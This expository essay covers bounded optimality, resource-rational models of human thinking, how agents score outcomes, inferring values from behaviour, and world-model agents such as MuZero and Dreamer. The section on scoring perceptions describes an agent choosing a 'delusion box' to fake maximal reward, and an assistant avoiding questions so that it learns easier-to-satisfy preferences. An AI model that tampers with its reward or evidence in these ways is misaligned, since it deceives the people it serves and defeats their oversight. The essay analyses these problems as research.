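The value of computation applies to one decision at a time. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) shifted the focus from individual decisions to the program that makes them. They wanted a standard that a real machine could meet. The usual standard in AI had required a program to find the best action eventually, and they point out that a chess program could meet it while taking $10^{50}$ times too long.

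Their alternative is bounded optimality. Let $\mathcal{L}_M$ be the set of all programs that a machine $M$ can run, and let $V$ be the average utility of what happens when $M$ runs a program in the environments $\mathbf{E}$ that it might face. The bounded-optimal program is

$$l_{\text{opt}}=\arg\max_{l\in\mathcal{L}_M} V(l,M,\mathbf{E})$$

Some program always meets this standard, because a machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs and at least one of them does as well as any other. All that counts is how well the agent does, including what it loses by being slow, so the program doesn't have to simulate anything. It might plan, follow habits or settle for a good enough option. Thomas Griffiths, a psychologist and computer scientist at Princeton, points out in a piece for Edge that deciding to pull a pedestrian out of the way of a car is not much use if the decision takes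 more than a few seconds.

Russell and Subramanian use the example of a machine that reads the address on each letter and has to send it to the right bin before the next letter arrives. Suppose the next letter is equally likely to come at any moment in the next ten seconds. The machine has a quick method that takes 2 seconds and earns 0.2 on average, a middling one that takes 5 seconds and earns 0.5, and a careful one that takes 7 seconds and earns 0.7. If the next letter arrives before the machine has an answer, it earns nothing. The quality and timing of the methods are Russell and Subramanian's, and the other machine speeds are added here:

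| Speed of the machine | Quick method | Middling method | Careful method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | **0.12** | 0 | 0 |
| Original | 0.16 | **0.25** | 0.21 |
| Double | 0.18 | 0.38 | **0.46** |

In this example, running several methods in turn does no better than running the best one alone. The best program differs from row to row because the hardware differs, while the letters, bins and rewards stay the same.

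### Applying the standard to people

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, treat the human brain as the machine. A psychologist who uses their method starts from the problem that someone has to solve, makes assumptions about what the brain can do and what it costs, works out which strategy would be best within those limits, and compares it with what people do. In a simplified form, the best strategy is

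$$h^*=\arg\max_{h\in H_B}\big(\mathbb{E}[u(\text{result of }h)]-\mathbb{E}[\text{cost of }h]\big)$$

where $H_B$ contains the strategies that the brain $B$ can carry out. Earlier theories of rational behaviour left out the costs, and so counted as a mistake every choice that fell short of the ideal. Theories that explained mistakes by saying that people have limits often didn't say what the limits were. Lieder and Griffiths want psychologists to specify the limits and then derive the mistakes.

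People overestimate the chance of extreme events. Griffiths (2019), in *Humans*, gives the example of someone who thinks too much about sharks when deciding whether to go snorkelling. He argues that giving extreme events extra weight can be a good use of a few simulations. In Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers, someone who imagined outcomes as often as they really happen would need to imagine 38 shots to be 99.9 per cent sure of imagining the bullet at least once. Someone who imagined only three shots would miss it more than half the time, and might decide to play.

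Griffiths's solution is to imagine each outcome in proportion to its probability multiplied by how good or bad it is. If surviving is worth 1 and dying is worth −1,000, the person will imagine the bullet first 99.5 per cent of the time. They will overestimate how likely the bullet is, but will quickly decide not to fire the gun. The same habit makes shark attacks and plane crashes seem more common than they are.

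Griffiths also describes a case in which a limited agent does better with a false belief. He found that a person planning a twenty-year career who can look only about five years ahead benefits from overestimating the chance of good events. This is probably because many careers begin with years of study or low pay, and optimism can make up for the later rewards that the person can't foresee. If this is right, making an agent's model more accurate without increasing its planning depth could make its choices worse.

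### Deciding how long to think

Working out whether a simulation is worth running also takes thought. *On Agent-Based Modeling of Complex Systems* (Das, 2006) describes the economist John Conlisk's version of this problem. Instead of solving a problem $P$, a person should solve $F(P)$, which takes the effort of thinking into account. But thinking about $F(P)$ also takes effort, so the person should solve $F(F(P))$, and so on forever. Das notes that most researchers have stopped after the first step and assumed that it was good enough.

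It is probably often worth checking whether a simulation would help before running it. Suppose a simulation costs 3. In half of an agent's decisions the options are close and simulating improves the choice by 5, and in the other half it changes nothing. Compared with never simulating, simulating every time loses 0.5 per decision on average. If a check that costs 0.2 correctly identifies whether the options are close, the agent can simulate only when they are and gain 0.8. Even if the agent knew when to simulate at no cost, it would gain only 1, so thinking about whether to do the check can add at most 0.2. The agent could also think about whether to do that thinking, and so on without end, but there would soon be almost nothing left to gain.

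This reply assumes that the agent already knows that a quick check is worth 0.2. Under bounded optimality, the agent doesn't have to work this out, because a designer chooses its program once, or learning and evolution shape it over many decisions. The agent then just runs the program. Similarly, a person who thinks longer about choosing a house than a sandwich doesn't have to calculate that the house deserves more thought. Das accepts that this is more reasonable than asking an agent to solve the problem afresh each time, but he points out that the designer still has to do the work.

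### Which program, and for which problems

The designer may have no hope of finding a strictly optimal program. Russell and Subramanian imagine a chess computer with 8 megabytes of memory, which can hold any one of $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. One of these programs plays best under tournament conditions, but nobody knows which. Das argues that for any reasonably complex problem, finding the best program will be incredibly hard, and proving that a given program is the best may be too.

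He adds that the best program depends on which problems the agent will meet. If the next letter always arrived after exactly ten seconds, the original sorting machine should use the careful method instead of the middling one. A designer who expected the wrong letters would build the wrong machine, even with a proof that it was optimal for the expected letters. The problem is harder for an agent that has to hold conversations, order food and buy plane tickets, because it may have to share its memory and time among so many tasks that it isn't the best possible agent at any of them.

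Das still thinks that bounded optimality is the right aim. He proposes that designers use the best known program for the range of problems they expect, and test it on problems that are as realistic as possible. He judges a program by whether we would let it act for us if we had to hand over our own decisions. This is sensible engineering, but it no longer lets us determine how much simulation is right. We can only compare known programs, and there may be a much better one that no one has thought of yet.

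The same difficulty affects claims about people. If human thinking suits the problems our ancestors faced, it may work badly in a modern airport. We can't infer that people run the right number of simulations today just because evolution had a long time to adjust that number.

### Whether anything would count as optimal

If considering the train would have lost the traveller 6 points and gained only 5, the traveller was right to drive without considering it. A critic can object that this argument can excuse any behaviour if whoever makes it is free to choose how many points are lost by thinking. For example, it could excuse someone who loses a thousand pounds by not reading a contract, by assuming that they find reading very unpleasant.

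The objection is fair when a researcher picks the cost after seeing the behaviour, but an assumed cost also leads to predictions that researchers can test. If considering the train costs 6, the same traveller should consider it when the likely gain is 20. People should think longer when the stakes rise and less when they are in a hurry, and a cost estimated from one task should predict what they do in another. Theories of this kind can fail, and Callaway and colleagues found that people's planning departed from the model's predictions. Volunteers also stopped simulating at a large loss just as readily when stopping cost them money, which is hard to explain as saving effort.

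Supporters don't claim that everything people do is a good use of limited resources. When the political scientist Robert Axelrod objected that people eat too much sugar even after learning that it is bad for them, Griffiths agreed that not all such behaviour comes from limited computation. Many supporters use optimality to generate theories to test, without asserting that people are optimal. This makes the method easier to defend, but it means they can't use it as evidence that people evaluate the right number of outcomes. That evidence has to come from experiments, which have had mixed results.

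### Faster hardware and different choices

If the best way to evaluate actions depends on the hardware, a machine built to evaluate them exactly as people do would usually waste its hardware. Lieder and Griffiths treat a person's limits as fixed when they derive the best strategy, and acknowledge that a large enough change in those limits may mean deriving the strategy again.

In the example with the bus and the car, the traveller lost half a point for each imagined drive. A machine that lost only a tenth as much per drive should continue until successes and failures differ by six. It would imagine about 17 drives instead of 3.6, and would pick the better option about 98 per cent of the time instead of 80. Even if the machine and the person had the same model and goals, and both used their resources perfectly, they would often choose differently.

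They would still be doing the same kind of thing, since both imagine drives and stop when one side is far enough ahead. Russell and Subramanian speculated that good designs might stay the same across a fairly wide range of machine speeds. They looked for programs that may not be the best on a given machine but, on a machine faster by some fixed factor, would do at least as well as any other program on the original. One such program runs methods with increasingly long time limits and keeps the best answer so far. In the three-method example, it does better on a machine four times faster than the best program does on the original machine. So a faster machine may be able to use a person's method and just run it for longer. In the letter-sorting table, however, doubling the speed was enough to change which method was best.

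Many problems take exponentially longer to solve exactly as they get bigger, so any agent that has to act in time must use shortcuts, and shortcuts produce biases. Some people conclude that any machine with general intelligence would share human biases, but its biases could be different. According to Griffiths, people overestimate the danger from sharks because they can imagine only a few outcomes. A machine that can easily imagine thousands doesn't need this bias in a game of Russian roulette, because imagining 38 shots takes almost no computation.

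To be 99.9 per cent sure of including a one-in-a-million danger at least once, a machine would need to simulate about 7 million outcomes. It might therefore have to favour extreme outcomes, as people do, though it could record how strongly it favoured them and correct its estimates. A faster machine would still have limits, but would reach them with rarer events and larger problems. Its mistakes would be most like those of humans where it had similar limits.

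Griffiths thinks that human limits help shape the kind of intelligence people have. He points out that Garry Kasparov could evaluate perhaps three moves a second, while IBM's chess computer Deep Blue could evaluate at least 100,000, yet Kasparov still won some of their games. A player who can evaluate so few moves has to choose carefully which ones to evaluate. In 2019 Griffiths doubted that more data and computation would lead to systems as general as people. AI systems have since become far more general with much more of both, which counts against his doubt, although their designers have also improved how the systems use their computation.

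Griffiths's argument that people allocate their thinking carefully doesn't depend on that prediction. It also gives a reason for a machine to understand how people evaluate actions, even if the machine evaluates them differently. He imagines a very powerful system that tries to work out what humans want by watching them. If it saw that nobody has cured cancer and assumed that people always choose the best action for their goals, it would conclude that they don't much mind cancer, when they want a cure and can't work out how to find one.

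## Where the scores come from

Griffiths's imagined system could predict everything people do about cancer and still be wrong about whether they want a cure. Similarly, an agent that could perfectly simulate the result of each of its options would still need a way to decide which result to prefer.

### The same predictions and opposite choices

Suppose two people have the same world model and tickets for the same flight. One is going to a friend's wedding and values catching the flight at 100 and missing it at 0. The other has to give a speech and would love an excuse to stay home, so he values missing the flight at 100 and catching it at 0. As before, driving subtracts 10 and the train subtracts 20.

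| What they know | Option | Score for the wedding guest | Score for the reluctant speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The usual probabilities | Drive | 70 | 10 |
| The usual probabilities | Train | 75 | −15 |
| The car will be late and the train on time | Drive | −10 | 90 |
| The car will be late and the train on time | Train | 80 | −20 |

With the usual probabilities, the guest prefers the train by 5 points and the speaker prefers the car by 25. A perfect forecast widens these margins to 90 and 110. It helps each of them get what they want, but they still choose differently.

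The same is true of moral choices. *Action, Outcome, and Value* (Cushman, 2013) points out that whatever leads people to favour saving five lives over one must make saving the five seem better, as well as represent that five is more than one.

A complete model of the world would include people's opinions and, if there are any, facts about what is good. But something would still have to make an agent score outcomes by the facts it knows. The speaker, for example, drives even though he already knows that his hosts want him to come.

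### Scoring what the agent will perceive

The simplest thing for an agent to score is its own future perceptions. AIXI does this, since its reward is part of what it perceives. The designer doesn't have to describe the world, and an agent that scores only its perceptions seems to have less to predict.

An agent that scores only its perceptions can raise its score by changing them and nothing else. A traveller who scored only what they saw would give the same score to boarding the plane and to seeing themselves board it through a headset. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) describes a version of this problem by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, who imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite its observations before receiving them. The box can show the agent the highest possible reward, 1, at every step.

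Let $P$ be the agent's estimate of the probability that such a box exists, and let $r$ be the average reward it could earn honestly if the box does exist. Trying to use the box is worth at least $P$. Ignoring it is worth at most $rP + (1-P)$, even if the agent would get a perfect reward in any world without a box. The agent therefore prefers the box when

$$P > \frac{1}{2-r}$$

If honest work earns 0.8, the agent will use the box once it is more than about 83 per cent sure that the box exists. It can become more certain by exploring. Hibbard notes that these arguments fall short of complete proofs, but they don't depend on how the agent makes its predictions. They also apply to AIXI, so even an agent with the best possible predictions would choose the box.

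### Scoring states of the modelled world

Hibbard's solution starts from how he thinks about his dogs. He can't see or hear them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he is glad they are reasonably happy. He is scoring his model of the dogs, not what he currently perceives. Since he wants the dogs to be well, he has a reason to avoid anything that would mislead him about them.

An agent can do the same in two steps. It first learns a model $q$ of its environment, then scores the states that the model represents:

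$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z)$$

Here $h$ is everything the agent has done and observed, and $z$ is one possible history of the model's internal states, including those the agent can't observe. The agent scores each possible history and averages the scores, weighting each by its history's probability.

In one of Hibbard's two examples, the agent has to guess the next setting of something like a switch. The switch keeps each setting for four steps and then gets a new one at random. An agent that watches the switch can be right on three steps out of four and half the time on the other, for an average score of 0.875. The agent does not use a delusion box, because it would then lose track of the switch and its average would fall to 0.5.

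This agent avoids the box because it needs information to score well. Hibbard points out that in a fully predictable world, an agent with an accurate model would gain nothing by looking. He gives examples but no proof that covers all agents of this kind.

He does prove that, under certain assumptions, an agent won't change its own scoring function to make delusion attractive, because it judges the change by its present scores. The wedding guest wouldn't take a pill that made missing weddings delightful, since the guest can foresee that taking it would mean missing the wedding.

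Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, also find that an agent has no incentive to delude itself if its scores depend only on the true state of the world. But they add that an agent still learning what its scoring function should be may tamper with the evidence so that it learns a function that is easier to satisfy. For example, an assistant that learns its owner's wishes by asking might avoid questions that could reveal wishes that are hard to satisfy.

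The designer's scoring function also has to refer to the right things in the agent's model of the world. Hibbard gives the example of a function that is 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The designer writes this function before the agent has learned its model, so the agent has to find what matches "John Smith" and "healthy" in the finished model. If it can't, it can't score anything and can only fail or keep looking.

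### When the categories change

Even if the agent finds a match, it may lose it later. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers agents that replace their ontology, the basic categories of their models. Suppose an agent that knows only classical physics has the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, which its designer defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, and may not appear at all, its goal no longer refers to anything in the model.

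De Blanc's test case is much simpler. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four places, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. De Blanc translates the goal as follows:

1. A program looks for a table $\phi$ that translates each new place into old places, with probabilities, and another table that translates back.
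2. It checks whether each model can stand in for the other. It translates a place into the other model, predicts the result of a move there, translates the result back, and compares it with the original model's prediction. It does the same for what the agent would see.
3. It adjusts both tables little by little to reduce the differences. De Blanc ran it ten times from random starting points and kept the best result.
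4. The new score of a place is the average of the old scores, weighted by the translation:

$$U_{\text{new}}(s)=\sum_{s'}\phi(s'\mid s)\,U_{\text{old}}(s')$$

In the best result, each end of the new corridor matched the same end of the old one, and the new middle place was split about evenly between the two old middle places. The right-hand end still scored 1 and everywhere else scored 0, as most people would expect.

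De Blanc grants that, at a stretch, the agent should perhaps stand one step short of the end, since the corridor is longer than the agent thought. That would be right if the designer had wanted the agent under a lamp three steps from the left-hand end. The designer's purpose doesn't change either model, so comparing their structures can't show where the agent should stand.

People can often solve this kind of problem because they know why they have a goal. If the airline cancels the wedding guest's flight and puts everyone on another plane, "catch my flight" no longer refers to anything, but the guest boards the other plane because it also goes to the wedding. An agent that had only the original goal would need some other way to tell that the new plane was just as good.

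De Blanc calls his method ad hoc, and it would take too much computation for large models. He also considers scoring perceptions instead, which would avoid the problem because perceptions stay the same when the model changes. He rejects this because designers care about what happens in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for that. A more complete model therefore improves an agent's predictions, but adopting it can leave the agent less able to score them.

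### Scoring the action itself

An agent that scores actions directly, as habits do, can avoid both delusion boxes and changes of category, but it may keep valuing an action after the reason for it has gone. In experiments Cushman describes, a hungry rat learns to press a lever for food and then eats until it loses interest in food. Under some conditions the rat goes straight back to pressing the lever, but under others it behaves more as if it knows that the lever only brings food. This suggests that rats can score both actions and outcomes.

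Cushman argues that people's moral judgments also come from both kinds of scoring. His main evidence is how people judge two imaginary cases. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone flips a switch that sends it down a side track, where it will kill one. In the other, the only way to save the five is to push someone in front of the trolley. Most people approve of flipping the switch, but only a small minority approve of pushing, though one person dies and five live in both cases.

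According to Cushman, a person who simulates the outcomes will usually favour saving the five in both cases. But pushing people has a bad score of its own, learned from playground fights, punishments and films, while flipping a switch has no such history. *Models of morality* connects scoring by simulated outcomes with consequentialism, which judges actions by their outcomes, and scoring the actions themselves with deontology, which holds that certain actions are wrong whatever the outcome.

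The same idea could explain two other patterns. People judge it worse to harm someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect. Cushman suggests that a plan to use someone's death includes the step "harm a person", which has a bad learned score. People also judge it worse to poison someone than to withhold an antidote. Learned scores attach mainly to things people do, so not doing something may have no bad score of its own.

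### An experiment with pretend murders

*Simulating Murder* (Cushman, Gray and colleagues, 2012) tested whether people dislike harmful acts apart from their results. The study had 108 volunteers in three groups. One group performed violent acts that they knew were harmless: they hit an experimenter's false shin with a hammer, smashed a rubber hand with a rock, fired a replica gun in the experimenter's face, drew a rubber knife across his throat and smacked a realistic baby doll against a table. A second group watched someone else do these things, and a third did similar but peaceful things, such as cutting pretend bread. Before each act, an experimenter reminded the volunteers that it was pretend.

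The researchers measured how strongly the volunteers' blood vessels resisted the flow of blood, which tends to rise under unpleasant stress. These are the average changes from each person's resting level:

| Group | While thinking about the coming act | After the act |
|---|---|---|
| Performed pretend harm | 75 | 47 |
| Watched pretend harm | 34 | 10 |
| Performed harmless acts | 29 | −28 |

Cushman and colleagues reason that if volunteers reacted because they imagined an injured victim, those who watched the acts should have reacted as strongly as those who performed them. The performers reacted more strongly, which suggests that they disliked the act itself. This difference appeared before the first act.

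The evidence has weaknesses. The difference between performing and watching was only narrowly statistically significant, and the researchers had to exclude about a third of the volunteers' physical measurements, mostly because of faulty equipment or errors. Although the volunteers showed physical signs of discomfort, only one refused to perform any of the acts. For nearly everyone, knowing that no harm would follow outweighed the discomfort.

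A second line of evidence comes from asking people what upsets them. Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014) distinguish feelings about what an action involves from feelings about what it causes. Cushman describes studies by the same three researchers that asked people how upset they would be by stabbing a fellow actor with a fake stage knife, or by seeing a footballer break a leg. Dislike of performing harmful acts strongly predicted disapproval of sacrificing one person to save others, even when the questions were asked two years apart, while dislike of harmful outcomes was a weak predictor at best.

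### Can outcomes explain it after all?

Someone who thinks people score only outcomes can reply that "I injured him" is a different outcome from "someone else injured him". The person holding the hammer would be responsible for an accident, and may also imagine it more vividly than someone watching. If they were almost sure the act was safe, but thought there was a one in ten thousand chance of an injury they would score at −100,000, that chance would lower the act's score by 10.

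The volunteers' reports slightly support this reply. Those who performed the acts and those who watched reported feeling worse than the third group, with no clear difference between performers and watchers. *Beyond Trolleyology* also gives outcomes a larger role. In its different model of moral judgment, people's sensitivity to moral rules depends partly on their thoughts about an act's immediate effects, such as whether it harms or helps the target.

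Cushman accepts that acts get their scores from past outcomes. Pushing feels bad because it has usually led to tears or punishment, but it can feel bad without the person predicting tears this time. Similarly, the rat's lever press got its score from food, and the rat still pressed the lever when it didn't want any.

If the outcome-based reading counts every dislike of an act as a dislike of the outcome "I did that", no choice could count against it. Cushman suggests a better test, predicting that people will judge it worse to push someone to their death with their hands than with their buttocks, because pushing with the hands is a more typical way to do harm. The victim dies either way, and the force and contact can be the same, so a difference in judgment would be hard to explain by outcomes alone.

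On current evidence, people probably score both acts and outcomes, although the evidence is stronger for their feelings and judgments than for what they do. An agent that scored only outcomes would therefore leave out part of how people evaluate actions. This does not show that the agent would make worse choices. Cushman and colleagues point out that someone can sign a torture order or press a button that releases a bomb without the discomfort that hitting a doll produces.

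### Asking a simulated judge

If nobody can write down the right scoring function, an agent could use its world model to simulate a person, show the simulated person each predicted outcome, and take their judgment as the score. This is attractive because people can often recognise a good outcome without being able to explain what makes it good. Hibbard argues in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that people can't adequately describe their values with any set of rules, and that AI systems should learn those values statistically.

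The agent has to decide whether to score a future by the opinions of people today or of the people in it. If it used the opinions of the people in it, it could get a high score by changing them, for example by drugging everyone into contentment. Hibbard proposes a function that scores outcomes at one time from the perspective of humans at another, so people today can reject the drugged future even if its inhabitants would like it.

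An accurately simulated human judge would have a human's limits. The judge could think about only a few of an outcome's consequences, and might stop considering a plan at the first large loss. Mindermann and Armstrong cite research showing that people's assessments of their own values can depend on the order of the questions, and that thinking about the last digits of their social security number can change how much they will pay for something. An agent that simulated such a judge could get a different verdict by describing the same outcome differently. If it searched for the description that got the most favourable verdict, it would tend to find the most misleading one.

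Copying these mistakes is a success if the aim is only to evaluate actions as people do. A designer who wants the agent to choose well will want to idealise the judge by adding knowledge, time to think and freedom from bias, and someone then has to decide what counts as an improvement. A judge who thinks for a year may disagree with one who thinks for a century. There may also be disagreement between a judge who vividly imagines each victim of a policy and one who calmly compares the numbers, and each could regard the other as biased.

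People don't agree on what an ideal judge would think, even in simple cases. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about which choices were rational in a well-known problem about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one answer. The philosopher John Rawls proposed reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and judgments about particular cases until they fit together. Mindermann and Armstrong describe such proposals as underdefined and disputed. To choose between idealised judges, the designer needs a standard for good judgment, which is much like what the judge was supposed to provide.

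### What behaviour can't reveal

An agent might instead infer people's values from what they do. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone is not enough, even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which contains the person's values, and a planner $p$, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's biases and oversights. The observer knows the resulting behaviour $\pi$ and wants to find $R$ from

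$$p(R)=\pi$$

This is like knowing that two numbers multiply to 12 and trying to work out the first. Suppose a traveller always drives to the airport. At least five explanations fit:

| What the traveller values | How the traveller chooses |
|---|---|
| Saving money | Compares the car and the train and takes the better one |
| Catching the flight | Never thinks of the train |
| Nothing | Drives regardless |
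| Driving to the airport | Always does whatever they value most |
| Wasting money | Always takes the worse option |

The first two explanations are sensible, but they call for different help. A machine should find cheaper parking if it accepts the first, and mention the train if it accepts the second. The last three are absurd, but they predict the traveller's behaviour just as well.

More observation can't settle whether the traveller overlooked the train or preferred to drive, because any behaviour fits some set of values that can change with circumstances. If the traveller switches to the train as soon as a friend mentions it, the obvious explanation is that they hadn't thought of it, but they might instead value driving until someone mentions a train, and value the train after that.

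Scientists usually deal with this sort of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and argue that it favours the wrong ones:

1. Any explanation that fits has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour.
2. The third explanation needs almost nothing more. It consists of the behaviour and the instruction to ignore all values. The fourth just adds a reward for doing whatever the traveller does anyway.
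3. A sensible explanation needs extra detail, such as which options the traveller overlooks, when, and how strongly each bias affects them. It is therefore probably longer.
4. The fifth explanation is the first with both parts reversed. The two reversals cancel out, so the behaviour is the same and the program is hardly any longer.

The argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, and its third step is a conjecture, supported by evidence about how complicated human biases are. The reversal in the fourth step is harder to avoid. An observer can't use simplicity to determine whether someone is good at getting what they want or equally good at getting what they hate.

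An observer who knows nothing about the planner can't rule out a large loss by making their machine act cautiously either. Whatever the machine does, its loss under some possible values is at least half the largest loss that any behaviour could cause.

### Assumptions that help

People constantly infer what others want, and often agree about it. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observing behaviour. They call these assumptions normative because they concern what people are likely to value and what counts as approximately rational.

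Machine learning researchers often assume that people are more likely to choose better options but don't always do so. Usually, the probability of choosing an option is taken to be proportional to $e^{V}$, where $V$ is the option's value. Under this assumption, if someone drives on 80 per cent of trips and takes the train on the rest, driving must be better for them by $\ln 4$, or about 1.4 units. The assumption rules out a traveller who always takes the worse option, but it treats every regular mistake as a preference. Someone who prefers the train and takes it whenever they think of it, but thinks of it on only one trip in five, would also drive on 80 per cent of trips.

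An observer could tell these two people apart by reminding them about the train before each trip, assuming that reminders affect what people think of but not what they value. The first person would probably still drive most of the time, while the second would always take the train. The assumption is plausible for a brief reminder, but not for an advertising campaign.

Other methods assume particular flaws in how people plan. Mindermann and Armstrong cite work by Owain Evans and colleagues, who infer people's preferences together with specific planning flaws, such as not looking far enough ahead. This should work when people have the flaws the method assumes. Mindermann and Armstrong call a more flexible method a promising first try. It starts with a planner that usually picks better options and adjusts it to fit a person's systematic mistakes.

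One could also infer people's values from what they do by assuming, as resource-rational analysis does, that they make good use of limited thinking. Mindermann and Armstrong think this would be extremely difficult in practice. They add that if the theory explains biases by what was useful to our ancestors, it assumes that people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they are not. Evidence about how people think, such as which obstacles they look at when planning a route through a maze, could help show whether someone overlooked an option, but it wouldn't by itself show which of their thoughts express their values.

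More recent theorems about world models rely on the same kind of assumptions. Richens and colleagues proved in 2025 that an agent's model can be recovered from its choices, given that they set its goals and assumed a limit on how often it failed. Recovering the goals instead requires assumptions about the agent's model and planning. Lu and colleagues showed in 2026 that a false model can explain bad choices. For example, the traveller may want to catch the flight and have thought of the train, but wrongly believe that it is usually late. An observer could test this by offering a bet on whether the train will arrive on time, but would have to assume that the traveller wants to win.

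## What artificial agents with and without simulators have shown

Designers of game-playing programs and robots rarely have to infer what anyone values, because they can set the score themselves. They might count a win as 1 and a loss as −1, or give a robot a photograph of how the table should look when it has finished. Because the scoring is settled, it is easier to see how much a simulator helps an agent choose.

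Zhu describes two ways for an agent to use a world model. It can plan with the model when it chooses an action, or it can learn a policy beforehand from experience simulated with the model. An agent can also learn a policy without a simulator. Researchers have built successful agents of all three kinds.

### MuZero plans without redrawing the board

AlphaZero searched through positions in chess and Go using rules that its programmers had given it. Its successor, MuZero, had to learn for itself what moves do. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues described it in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2020). It has three parts:

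$$s_0=h(\text{recent positions}),\qquad (r_k,s_k)=g(s_{k-1},a_k),\qquad (p_k,v_k)=f(s_k)$$

The first part, $h$, turns what MuZero sees into a list of numbers, $s_0$. The second, $g$, takes such a list and a move, and predicts the reward and the next list. The third, $f$, estimates from a list which moves are worth considering and how well the game will go. MuZero chooses a move roughly like this:

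1. It starts from $s_0$ and follows moves that look promising or that it has rarely tried, using $g$ to predict where each one leads.
2. When it reaches a list it has not met before, it scores the list with $f$ and uses the score to update its estimates of the moves that led there.
3. It repeats this 800 times in a board game, or 50 times in an Atari video game, and then favours the move it tried most often.

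Training adjusts all three parts of MuZero so that their predictions, up to five moves ahead, match the rewards, the results and the moves that the search rated highest. It does not require the model's internal state to preserve the whole board, so reconstructing the board from that state may not be possible. MuZero is the best-known example of value equivalence, in which a model has to be accurate only about what affects the scores.

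MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, did slightly better at Go, and set a new record across 57 Atari games. Simulating and scoring actions was enough to play games like these well, even with a model that couldn't be used to describe the board.

How much the simulation helped depended on the game. When MuZero had 50 seconds for each Go move instead of a tenth of a second, its rating rose by more than 1,000 Elo points, an advantage that should win it about 99.7 per cent of the points against the weaker version. In Atari games the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations, and a fully trained MuZero still played well with only one, which in effect meant choosing a move without looking ahead. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the Atari model was less accurate, and that MuZero had already learned from its earlier searches to choose good moves without searching.

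Later work supports this explanation. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Jessica Hamrick and colleagues varied MuZero's search and found that planning helped most while the agent was learning. Shallow searches did as well as more complex ones except in the hardest reasoning tasks. In *What Model Does MuZero Learn?* (2023), Jinke He and colleagues found that the model was poor at evaluating ways of playing that differed from those in its training, which limits how much MuZero can improve its play by planning. For example, it may fail to identify a good style of opening that it has never played.

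### Dreamer practises in imagination

The agent Dreamer doesn't look ahead when it acts. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks Through World Models*, describe its third version, which learns in a loop:

1. It acts in the real task and stores what happens.
2. It trains a world model on these records to predict rewards and the next state, in a compressed form from which it can also reconstruct the image on the screen.
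3. It starts from a stored moment and imagines the next 15 steps, choosing the imagined actions with its current policy.
4. A critic estimates the rewards beyond those 15 steps, and the agent changes its policy to favour the actions that turned out better in imagination.

Dreamer learns its policy through simulation, but in the real task it picks actions directly from that policy without simulating their outcomes. An observer who studied only the moment of choice would therefore miss that its good choices come from simulation.

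Dreamer learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings. The most famous was finding a diamond in the video game Minecraft, which requires gathering wood, making better and better tools, and digging deep underground. Dreamer was the first agent to do this without human examples. The model-free agents that Hafner and colleagues tested for comparison got as far as making an iron pickaxe but never found a diamond.

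An agent can also find diamonds without a world model. In 2022, OpenAI trained a model-free agent called VPT to imitate people in about 70,000 hours of Minecraft video, then improved it by trial and error. It made a diamond pickaxe in about 2.5 per cent of its ten-minute games. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced a newer agent, Dreamer 4, which learned from about 2,500 hours of recorded play and then practised entirely inside its world model. It found diamonds in fewer than 1 per cent of its games, although each success took more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The percentages are not comparable because the agents had different goals and time limits, but the results suggest that a world model mainly reduces the amount of experience an agent needs.

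Dreamer also gives some reason to doubt that a model should predict only what affects the scores. It did much worse when Hafner and colleagues stopped its model from learning by reconstructing images. Its performance fell less when they stopped the model from learning by predicting rewards and values. This is probably because rewards are rare in many tasks, so an agent that learned only from them would have little to learn from. Predicting details that don't affect the scores may therefore help an agent learn its model, even if the finished model could do without those details.

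### A robot compares predictions with a picture

In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), Assran, Bardes and colleagues at Meta presented the closest thing so far to a working version of LeCun's architecture. They trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video to predict a numerical summary of each missing part of a scene, rather than its pixels. They then trained a second network on less than 62 hours of video from a robot arm to predict how the arm's movements would change the summary.

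To move a cup, the robot gets a picture of the cup in the right place. It turns this picture and its present view into summaries, $z_g$ and $z$, and looks for the action that brings the predicted summary closest to the goal:

$$a^*=\arg\min_a \big|\,P(z,a)-z_g\,\big|$$

The search starts with random actions. It keeps those whose predicted results are closest to the goal, tries new actions similar to them, and repeats this several times. The robot carries out the best action, looks again and starts over.

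Assran and colleagues tried this on robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training videos. Success rates ranged from 25 per cent for grasping a box to 100 per cent for moving the hand to a given point. The robot picked up an object and put it in the right place in 80 per cent of trials with a cup and 65 per cent with a box. Octo, a robot policy trained to imitate demonstrations without a simulator, succeeded in 15 per cent of trials with the cup and 10 per cent with the box. The two systems had learned from different data, so planning may not explain the whole gap.

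Assran and colleagues also planned with Cosmos, a model that generates realistic video. Cosmos took about four minutes to choose each action, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, and never completed the task of picking up an object and placing it. So a model that doesn't generate pixels, like V-JEPA 2, can be both faster and more useful for planning, as LeCun had argued.

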